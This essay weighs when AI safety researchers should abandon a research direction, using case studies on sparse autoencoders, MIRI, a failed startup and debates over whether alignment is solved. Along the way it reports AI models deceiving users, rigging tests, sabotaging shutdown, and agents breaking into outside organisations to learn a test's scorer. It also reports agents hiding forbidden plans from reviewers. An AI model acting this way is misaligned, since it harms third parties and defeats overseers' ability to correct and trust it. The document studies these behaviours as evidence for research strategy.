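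The method's weakness is that nobody knows these percentages for a new direction, so a researcher who wants to continue can always decide afterwards that the milestone was the slow kind. That is a good reason to write the percentages down beforehand, even as guesses.

### Sunk cost and quitting too early

Whether 8% is enough depends on what else the researcher could do. Suppose success is worth 100 units and takes five years, while a year of other work is worth 2 units. After the first year, finishing takes four more years, in which other work would produce 8 units, so continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 8%. The researcher should continue at 33% and stop at 1.4%. The slow direction, at about 8%, is almost exactly at break-even.

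The year already spent doesn't appear in this calculation, because it is gone whatever the researcher does next. Continuing the work just to justify that year is the sunk cost fallacy. Skills and software from that year count only for what they will add from now on, so five years of experience with a method that doesn't work may be worth very little.

The opposite mistake is to quit because a direction will probably fail. A researcher who commits to all five years in this example gains nothing on average, since a 10% chance of 100 units is worth the 10 units given up. But a researcher who will stop if the informative milestone doesn't appear gives up only 2 units in the first year for a 27% chance of reaching a position worth about 25. That plan gains nearly 5 units on average, or more than two years of other work, even though it still fails nine times out of ten. Someone who quits after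 six months, before the milestone was due, has given up 1 unit and learned little.

A direction can also be worth continuing for the field after it stops being worthwhile for the person working on it. If ten independent directions each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten researchers quit because their own project will probably fail, the field loses that chance.

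Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has worked on AI safety for four years, thinks it would be suspicious never to change direction. During a talk he gave on interpretability in Paris, someone asked what the point of it was, and he had no real answer. He later worked backwards from an AI catastrophe to the steps that might prevent it, couldn't connect his research to any of them, and moved to policy and governance.

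The invented numbers support Segerie's claim. If 73% of new directions miss their first milestone, someone who has started four and never dropped one has probably not been checking whether they were failing. But his own reason for leaving interpretability was not evidence against it. One reader replied that interpretability is meant to tell aligned systems from misaligned ones when their stated reasoning can't be trusted, and Segerie had already described his story as mostly a criticism of how he had approached the work. He has also taken up work he once doubted. Two years ago he argued that testing AI models might do more harm than good, because the results never stopped a release. His organisation now runs such tests for the EU's AI Act, which gives the tests some legal force.

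### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders is a rare case in which a team published its prediction, its baseline and its measured results. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that rewrites this list using a large dictionary of "latents", only a few of which may be active at once, and then rebuilds the list from them. Researchers hoped that each latent would match a concept, such as flattery or a question mark, so that people could read what the model was representing.

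Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against. In an earlier update, the Google DeepMind team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. Neither goal came with a result that would have led the team to stop. The team measured progress mostly by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations with a given number of active latents. Accuracy improved, but this was an easy milestone because nobody knew what a smaller error implied about understanding a model. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what it hoped.

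Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether SAEs could help detect when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually be useful for ambitious purposes, SAEs should already make something possible that was hard without them. They expected a detector based on a few SAE latents to pick up the essential concepts and ignore incidental patterns in the training data, and therefore to generalize better to unfamiliar prompts.

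The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples, and needs very little compute. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into answering, and the test set used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

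The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector using one SAE latent couldn't even fit the training prompts. A detector using about 20 could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

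Another check suggested that this happened because the SAEs were discarding information the task needed. When the team trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt by the original SAEs, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did succeed at one thing, exposing flaws in the data. A latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this flaw and others, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. They also tested SAE probes where they expected an advantage, including with scarce data and unreliable labels, and found no overall gain over good baselines. They had wanted SAEs to win, but in *takeaways from our recent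 work on sae probing*, they describe how promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

Smith and colleagues didn't think their own test was enough to justify changing direction. They cut back their research on SAEs because other groups had also found poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and because the few successes were mostly in contrived settings. They kept using SAEs for exploration, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws.

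Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even an SAE that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not have beaten a linear probe. In terms of the table, good and bad SAEs would then miss the milestone about equally often, so missing it would be little evidence of which kind the team had. Smith and colleagues partly agreed. They had become unsure whether the best possible SAE should beat a probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model.

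Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that he based his conclusion on all the evidence together. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them. The argument is sound, but several of the failures were also probing experiments and could share the fault that Marks described, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be. The poor results at removing knowledge and steering are harder to explain by that fault.

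Marks also thought some of the evidence counted against interpretability as a whole, and not only SAEs, because when an ordinary method beats an interpretability method at a task, interpretability is less necessary than people believed. He agreed that anyone who had counted on SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking had a lot to reconsider. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, described the most ambitious vision of interpretability as "probably dead".

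Later in 2025 the team made testing against simple methods its general approach, and its researchers now try the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described this as a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Each project now needs a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models.

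One of the team's examples comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in the company's existing tests but had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't find a better one.

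The new approach could make researchers quit too early. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet work, spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before it found anything interesting. A two-week limit might have ended that project. The Google DeepMind team accepts looser limits for people with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, but thinks most researchers have neither. A critic argues in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that work on understanding and work on improving a metric can't coexist for long, because the work on the metric displaces the work on understanding. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could do well on its proxy task by catching only explicit admissions. It recommends repeatedly checking the task against the goal, which works only if people are willing to abandon a task they are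 doing well at.

### MIRI's move to policy and communications

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, drew a much broader conclusion from its own lack of progress. It had changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but one of them, Yudkowsky, then decided that this was completely wrong. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and act, and in 2017 it began a programme with more engineering.

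In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI would continue its research, but doubted that it could succeed unless policy gave researchers more time.

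MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about persuasion. Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt had been the most-read page on TIME's website for a week, and US senators were asking experts for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. A researcher can reasonably leave a direction because another looks more promising, even if the first direction's prospects haven't changed.

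In 2020, MIRI judged that one programme had failed, citing its leaders' loss of hope as the evidence rather than a failed prediction. By 2024, it had extended that judgement to the whole field, which it thought was mostly working on problems other than the main difficulty. MIRI's own failures only weakly support this much broader claim.

One reader argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The reader added that most people see no sign of conceptual progress until it suddenly arrives. If so, years without visible progress should lower hopes for a research direction only a little. But the reader's examples, Einstein, Newton and Darwin, all succeeded.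 The examples don't include people who worked just as quietly and found nothing, so they can't show how often patience leads to a discovery.

People inside MIRI disagreed too. Lisa Thiergart thought research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards and persuade government advisers. She saw the failure of MIRI's earlier programmes as a reason to change what it researched, not to make research a lower priority.

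### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research was a startup that tried to automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask it to repeat an experiment with some change, and AI agents would write the code, run it and return a report. The founder closed it in 2026, after about 18 months, and published an account of what went wrong.

The technology was working fairly well by then. On RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, excluding outliers, using about $30,000 of computing. It reliably produced genuine results on six of the seven. But when the founder showed the product to a friend in February, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. The founder was exhausted and decided to continue only with funding. Coefficient Giving later declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

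Much of this evidence concerns the team. Coordinal's founder had split with two cofounders, was doing three jobs at once, and rarely showed anyone unfinished work. The founder estimated that the benchmark experiments should have come 6 to 10 months earlier, because outsiders could have judged them quickly. Coordinal was also short of money. It raised $125,000 and had to spend more than half of it on computing and contractors.

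A better team and more money would not have stopped large AI companies from releasing the same features as Coordinal. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, replaced an early version of Coordinal's system, and newer models soon matched or beat the system's benchmark results. This counts against a small outside group building such tools, but hardly against automating safety research, which was going ahead without Coordinal. In the terms of the earlier estimates, the direction was succeeding and the founder's counterfactual impact was close to zero. A milestone that measured only whether the system worked would not have shown this.

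The founder now does contract work on automation tools and is considering automated philosophy or advocacy.

### Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's move to genomics

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen concluded that alignment is too hard for the people now working on it. He spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, according to the podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). He still wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, and hopes to do it by enabling parents to have more intelligent children, some of whom might solve the problem or find a way around it.

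He is pessimistic because he thinks a highly capable AI must keep gaining knowledge, and he expects this to change it deeply, including parts that its designers thought were fixed. He argues that a property such as "doesn't kill people" will survive only if something about the AI's mind actively preserves it, and that nobody knows what that would be. He thinks most alignment research avoids this problem, and he compares solving it within 15 years to the ancient Greeks reaching the moon in that time. He thinks the field is short of original insight, which money can't buy.

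One reply to Benson-Tilsen's argument is that people could stay in charge of how an AI updates its goals, so its designers wouldn't need a property that survives every change. Another researcher told him that the argument wasn't clear enough to analyse. His evidence is also less independent than it may seem. Yudkowsky and Soares share his belief that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, and in *HIA and X-risk part 1* he gives Yudkowsky's opinion as one of his reasons. Seven years without a solution at one institute are evidence against its approach, but they are evidence against every living researcher's chances only when combined with the theoretical argument, which alignment researchers dispute.

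He now works mostly on building a field. In an update on the funding site Manifund, Benson-Tilsen reported a small conference in April 2025, a summit in June with over 100 attendees, a technical roadmap, and research on chromosome selection. The project had received about $106,500 through the site by early 2026, including one gift of $75,000. He argues that studies of living people have shown enough about which genes affect intelligence, and that the main work left is in stem cell biology.

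If people were more intelligent, they might also build dangerous AI faster. Benson-Tilsen answers that good outcomes need more new ideas than bad outcomes do, that a richer society would have less reason to gamble on AI, and that cleverer researchers would more easily see the danger. He also thinks that making people less intelligent clearly wouldn't reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one. But a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to build advanced AI, so the answer isn't as clear as he suggests.

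The usual objection is that AI will arrive first, since even children born today would need 15 or 20 years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen accepts that his work is almost useless if AI that far surpasses people arrives within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He believes current systems get most of their abilities from copying what people have already worked out, and still lack much of the ability to form new ideas.

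He also argues that the work is worthwhile even if AI will probably come soon. Suppose that each year, AI has a 5% chance of arriving if it hasn't already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is about 13% after 40 years and 8% after 50. If smarter people would end the danger in year 50, bringing that forward to year 40 cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, the gain is still about 1 point.

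These figures are for ten years' progress by a whole field. Suppose one person could bring the date forward from year 40 by a month. At 5% a year, this would cut the risk by about 0.055 percentage points, about 45 times the marginal safety researcher's effect in the earlier worked example. At 20% a year, it would cut the risk by about 0.00025 points, a fifth of that researcher's effect. Both results assume that smarter people would certainly end the danger, so anyone who doubts that should lower them. The case depends heavily on how soon AI arrives, though a successful ban, which Benson-Tilsen also supports, would give his work more time.

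He also argues that human intelligence enhancement is neglected, asking whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up enhancement. Some critics accept this but would prefer to enhance adults, who wouldn't need 20 years to grow up. He says he would probably join a project to enhance adults if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects adult enhancement to take decades, because nobody knows which intervention would work and each experiment could last months or years.

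His new direction does allow for stopping rules in the laboratory, since researchers can find out fairly quickly whether a method works in stem cells or animals. But he can't expect to find out for decades whether more intelligent people would make AI safer.

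## Deciding whether the problem still needs the same work

Benson-Tilsen left alignment because he thought it was too hard for the people working on it, whereas Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he had come to think alignment was much easier than he once feared. If Garriga-Alonso is right, another year of the same research adds little even if it succeeds. The same would be true if AI systems were soon going to do the research themselves. Stopping rules don't reveal either problem, because a project can reach every milestone on time and still produce something nobody needs any more.

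### Garriga-Alonso's argument

Garriga-Alonso worked on interpretability at Redwood Research and then joined FAR.AI, a nonprofit where, according to its page *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, he tried to understand what goals trained systems actually have. While there, he wrote in a profile for the Future of Life Institute that nobody knew how to point an AI accurately at human values, and that humanity would probably lose control of its future if this didn't change. He thought existing training methods were a start but might leave hidden goals that would surface as systems became more capable.

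On the older theory, developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the harder they train a system, the further it drifts from what they want. Companies then trained their models with more and more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a score strengthens whatever worked. In November 2025 Garriga-Alonso argued that the predicted drift wasn't happening. His claim was about intent alignment, which means that an AI does what its developer intends, and as far as he could see, the models had only become better at it.

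Garriga-Alonso went through the known kinds of misbehaviour, starting with deception. In a test by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade after colleagues told it about a coming merger and said that everyone was counting on the model. Garriga-Alonso thought the model had reasonably concluded that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. He pointed to a finding that clear instructions pushed the rate of misbehaviour close to either 0% or 100%. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a simple lie detector on a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for passing it. Lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though they never updated the detector to stop the model from learning to fool it.

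Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, as when a programming model rigs the tests its code must pass. Garriga-Alonso saw less of this than he had expected, and less with each new release. He thought jailbreaks worked by confusing a model about how to balance helpfulness against caution, so he expected them to fade as models improved. The results of FAR.AI's own research on this, however, were roughly evenly balanced.

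He gave most weight to chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. These contained many admissions of bad behaviour but no plans to take over the world. Even if the models were too weak to attempt a takeover, he expected some thoughts of one to have shown up, because the models were also too weak to hide them.

He reasoned about the future by a kind of induction. Today's models are aligned, he argued, and each generation is only a little more capable than the last, so each can help supervise and train the next. He concluded that existing tools would probably be enough, though people should keep doing the obvious things and watch for warning signs. He suggested giving more attention to animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger of one person seizing power permanently.

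He left FAR.AI the next month. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work (*No, alignment isn’t solved*, 2026).

### What his readers disputed

Many readers disagreed with Garriga-Alonso about how current models behave. One said that models lied to him every day. In his example, a chatbot invented quotations from a PDF it couldn't read, then invented more when he asked for real ones. Garriga-Alonso tried the same file. One version of the chatbot admitted at once that it couldn't read the text, and another found genuine quotations on the web without mentioning this. He called this a failure of reliability, not deliberate deception, but accepted that it was "a bit of an update". Another reader cited Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when asked to report that a task was impossible.

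Why a model invents a quotation matters more than whether the invention counts as a lie. The model may be bad at knowing what it has read, in which case better models should do it less. But if training has rewarded answers that look right to a hurried reader, better models may do it more convincingly. Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on the first explanation, but the PDF example is consistent with both.

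In other objections, readers accepted that current models behave well but denied that this tells us much. They argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough system may seek it whatever goal it was trained to pursue. One reader compared this with a chess program, which doesn't steer towards good endgames until it can tell which endgames are good, and then does so reliably. Garriga-Alonso replied that the models had been trained on plenty of text about power-seeking and could discuss it fluently, so they should at least be considering it by now. The reader thought the models had learned a great deal but had little ability to reason beyond it.

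When other readers challenged him about models resisting shutdown, Garriga-Alonso read some of the experiments. He dismissed the headline result of one because the instructions never made clear that the model itself would be shut down. But he agreed that a better version of the experiment gave meaningful results. In that version, Grok 4 sabotaged the shutdown almost every time, and several other models did so in about 40% of runs.

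He acknowledged a weakness in the induction, which is that a process of this kind may not be stable. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on its alignment, for example, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 82%. The true figure could be higher, because people can catch and repair a bad generation, or much lower if small errors grow with capability. He also agreed that nobody had tested his view on systems that keep learning after release.

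### Dalrymple, Leike, Greenblatt and Hubinger

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI more than most. In January 2026, as Transformer reported, he lowered it from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He is hopeful about using weaker, aligned models to monitor stronger ones, partly because current models have turned out more aligned than he expected.

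Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, shares some of this optimism because companies release models in small steps and can improve their safeguards along the way. He writes in the subtitle of *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He recalls that the first models to get heavy reinforcement learning were worrying. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged its tests. Later models improved, which is evidence that work can fix such problems. But Leike also told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because no model is really superhuman yet.

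Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he hoped. He expects many of these methods to break once models are far beyond human ability. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22*, he also argues that current models show a pattern of everyday misalignment that could become catastrophic if nobody fixes it.

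Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, replied to Garriga-Alonso in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He uses a scale of difficulty with one level comparable to the Apollo moon programme and a higher one comparable to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He thinks the evidence so far has done little to rule out the Apollo level. In a comment on the post, Garriga-Alonso answered that models which are "pretty smart and very aligned" can monitor their successors. He also doubted that any new model would gain a sudden, decisive advantage, because training is so expensive and progress has been so smooth.

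Garriga-Alonso, Greenblatt and Hubinger all agree that today's models are easier to align than many people predicted, and that nobody has tried current alignment methods on systems much more capable than their supervisors. Garriga-Alonso expects a smooth transition from today's models to those systems. Greenblatt expects many of the methods to fail at some point during that transition, and Hubinger thinks it is too early to say whether they will keep working. Good behaviour from current models is consistent with all three views, so more of it can't do much to settle the disagreement.

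### The incidents of 2026

Bad behaviour is more informative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

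Garriga-Alonso had argued that models misbehave mostly when they have reason to think someone wants them to. A hacking test invites hacking, but attacking an outside company goes well beyond any reasonable reading of the task. The apparent motive fits his view better, since it looks like reward hacking on a very large scale and nothing in METR's account suggests a plan to take over the world.

The incident counts against his belief that reward hacking was fading. In the November discussion, one reader had argued that unwanted tendencies surface as companies train models harder and run them for longer. Garriga-Alonso called this "empirically false", because misbehaviour had declined since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024. The reader's prediction now looks better than it did, though a single incident can't show whether the rate is rising. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations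 during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported another case, disclosed later the same month, but it was partly caused by Anthropic configuring the tests wrongly.

Garriga-Alonso's strongest argument was that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. OpenAI did contain its agents, but according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it worked out only on 20 July that they had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July. Hugging Face had made the breach public four days earlier. OpenAI found out soon enough for this attack, but a week's delay would leave little room for error with more capable agents.

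One reader went back to Garriga-Alonso's post in September 2026 and remarked that it had not aged well.

### What he does now

Garriga-Alonso's later view is narrower. On his MATS mentor page, he still calls the alignment of current models "basically solved" but says future ones still pose a risk. He thinks the strongest reasons for doubt concern models that companies have trained much more heavily on results and that keep updating themselves after release. He wants researchers to simulate this situation now. In one proposed project, they would train a model on faulty programming tasks that reward cheating, let it choose which examples it learns from, and see whether it avoids becoming a cheater.

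His other interest is coordination technology, tools that help groups cooperate when they have little reason to trust each other. If AI reliably does what its owners want, he expects the main danger to be conflict between the owners. For example, if two countries agreed to limit what their data centres run, an inspector could rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. But computers may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the results slightly and makes it hard to tell an honest operator from a cheat. Garriga-Alonso therefore proposes software that runs AI models quickly and always gives exactly the same output for the same input. He thinks it could reach about 80% of the speed of current software.

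He also wants to know whether different models can read each other's internal states, and whether this would expose lies in a game of deception such as *Among Us*. He describes himself as an independent researcher and offers to supervise two MATS scholars. He left his employer and one kind of alignment research, but judging by what he does in an ordinary week, he still does AI safety research.

### Why a lower risk estimate doesn't settle marginal impact

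Dalrymple's new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so on his view all future alignment research together can prevent at most 5 to 8 percentage points of extinction risk. That maximum is much lower than 40–50 points, but it is still well above the 0.5 points that the earlier worked example assumed for each doubling of the field. Somebody who found that example reasonable could therefore accept Dalrymple's estimate without changing anything.

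The effect of lower risk on marginal impact depends on how effort reduces risk. If each doubling of the field removes a fixed share of the risk, such as Hazem's 5%, marginal impact falls in proportion to the risk. If the risk drops from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of Dalrymple's two ranges, marginal impact becomes about seven times smaller.

But effort might instead shift the odds, so that it matters most when the outcome is in doubt. On a logistic curve, like the one Karnofsky described, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to

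R(1 − R)

where R is the risk. Near 0 or 1 this is tiny, because the outcome is almost certain either way. The table gives marginal impact under both assumptions, setting its value at a 45% risk to 1.

| Risk of catastrophe | Each doubling removes a fixed share of the risk | Effort shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 45% | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5% | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Going by the right-hand column, a researcher whose estimate falls from 99% to 45% should conclude that their marginal impact has risen 25-fold, so good news about alignment would be a reason to stay. For someone who starts at 45%, like Dalrymple, further good news lowers marginal impact in both columns, by a factor of four or seven. These changes are large, but the uncertainty about the effect of a doubling is probably just as large.

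Greenblatt thinks that risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He has written that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That is close to Dalrymple's figure, but it has nearly the opposite implication for a researcher deciding whether to leave, because reaching it would take a great deal of extra work.

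"By default" can also include continued safety work. One reader of Garriga-Alonso's post gave alignment by default a chance of about 40%, and explained that "default" meant hundreds of very smart people working day and night on existing methods. Another, who broadly agreed with the post, still put the chance of an AI takeover above 5% even if a tenth of all AI investment went to safety. Both forecasts depend on work by the researchers who read them. One researcher leaving wouldn't change the forecasts much, but they would no longer hold if all of those researchers left because of them.

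A problem may also need a different kind of work. AI professor Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. If he is right, a researcher's next year might be better spent on policy. Someone who accepts Christiano's 20–30% chance that current methods fail on more capable systems has a reason to keep doing technical research, but on those systems rather than on today's jailbreaks. A problem that is still as dangerous may also need fewer extra people because more are already working on it, as the researcher Andrew Critch argues about the control of AI.

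### When to stop training for the work

Someone asked on a forum when people should give up training for technical safety work because AI will be doing it before they are ready. The poster assumed that somebody can build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that does alignment research safely, and fast enough and at a large enough scale to make human efforts obsolete. If so, the most useful thing left for people is to make sure that AI companies build it, use it and follow its solution before they build something they can't control. There would be few jobs managing fleets of AI researchers, and beginners probably shouldn't have them.

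Earlier automation reduces the value of training new researchers more than the value of research by people already trained. Suppose human researchers will be useful for another four years and training takes two. If the four years shrink to two, a trained researcher loses half of their remaining useful years, while a new trainee loses both of the years they would have had after training. Hazem's estimate allowed 3.6 working years before automation, which leaves little time for lengthy training.

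The forum question doesn't specify which signs should make people stop, and this is hard to settle partly because "obsolete" can mean more than one thing. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for an AI that does every thinking task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People may still have to supervise it. He uses "hand-off" for the point where people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. Learning to run experiments is useful until roughly the MVP, but learning to judge them may be useful until hand-off, which could be much later.

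### Automated researchers on well-defined problems

Automation is already well advanced for problems with a clear score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to train known faults out of language models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They did the work during a fellowship at Anthropic, and their agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8. The ten faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

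For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, choose a method and write it up before it had any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, using the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

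If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. This is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by improving one and ignoring the rest. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model.

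The scores improved for all ten faults, as did performance on another benchmark that the agents' search had not used. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had published on at least one of the faults and had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

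The comparison favours the agents because they could try something, see the score and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. But the agents are so much cheaper per hour that this may not matter. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips they train on, while one person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200.

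More surprisingly, human advice didn't help. The team gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. But the agents in both groups had first read the same human research, and they relied on it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single approach from the literature. In one test, removing the survey of earlier work lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each condition was run only once.

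Every winning method made its model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for half of the faults. These methods passed the check for side effects because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The team confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The team warns that an agent making more effort to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

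In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. This is encouraging for Garriga-Alonso's induction, since a weaker model helped align a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from automated audits, which can't detect a fault nobody has thought to look for.

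### Open-ended research is harder to automate

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got much less encouraging results from research without a ready-made score. They gave agents running on the same Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, so writing code was evidently not their problem, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. A run with another company's model on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly.

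Bowkis and colleagues (2026) think automated alignment research could be dangerous where people can't reliably judge the results, an argument Chen and colleagues take seriously. If an agent makes a mistake and its supervisors share the blind spot, they accept the mistake as a finding. A company might then release a system relying on research that looks complete but is wrong. This can happen even if the agents aren't malicious.

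Carlsmith explains why some alignment research is harder to evaluate than the rest. Experiments give feedback, and people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Conceptual research, such as an argument about what a superhuman system would do, can often be tested only by people thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is any good. Researchers also usually have good reason to believe that a colleague who hands them a proof was trying to get it right, and they may not have that reason with an AI.

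Even so, Carlsmith is fairly hopeful. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking everything else, such as by testing ways to catch an AI that sabotages its research. He also points out that AI companies face similar problems when they automate their own work, so they have a commercial reason to solve them. He worries more that companies may have good automated researchers and still not give them enough computing power, or enough time before the next model.

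### Which tasks lose value and which gain

Automation can reduce the value of one hour of a researcher's week and raise the value of the next. In this invented example, a project takes 100 days, 80 for designing and running experiments and 20 for choosing what to measure and checking the results. Agents then do the first part 50 times faster. If a fraction f of the work speeds up by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

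1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If experiments take 80 days of a 100-day project (f = 0.8) and become 50 times faster (s = 50), the whole project becomes about 4.6 times faster. It now takes 21.6 days, 20 of which go to choosing and checking. A new colleague who doubled the speed of the experiments would have saved 40 days per project before this change, but would now save less than one. A colleague who doubled the speed of choosing and checking would still save 10 days per project, and the team can now do more than four times as many projects a year.

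The researchers most exposed to automation are those searching for better ways to train out a known fault with a public benchmark. Evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests they would do better to decide what the agents should aim at. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to new situations, so someone had to assemble a varied set. The team also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before including each benchmark. Suggesting a starting method to the agents had no measurable benefit.

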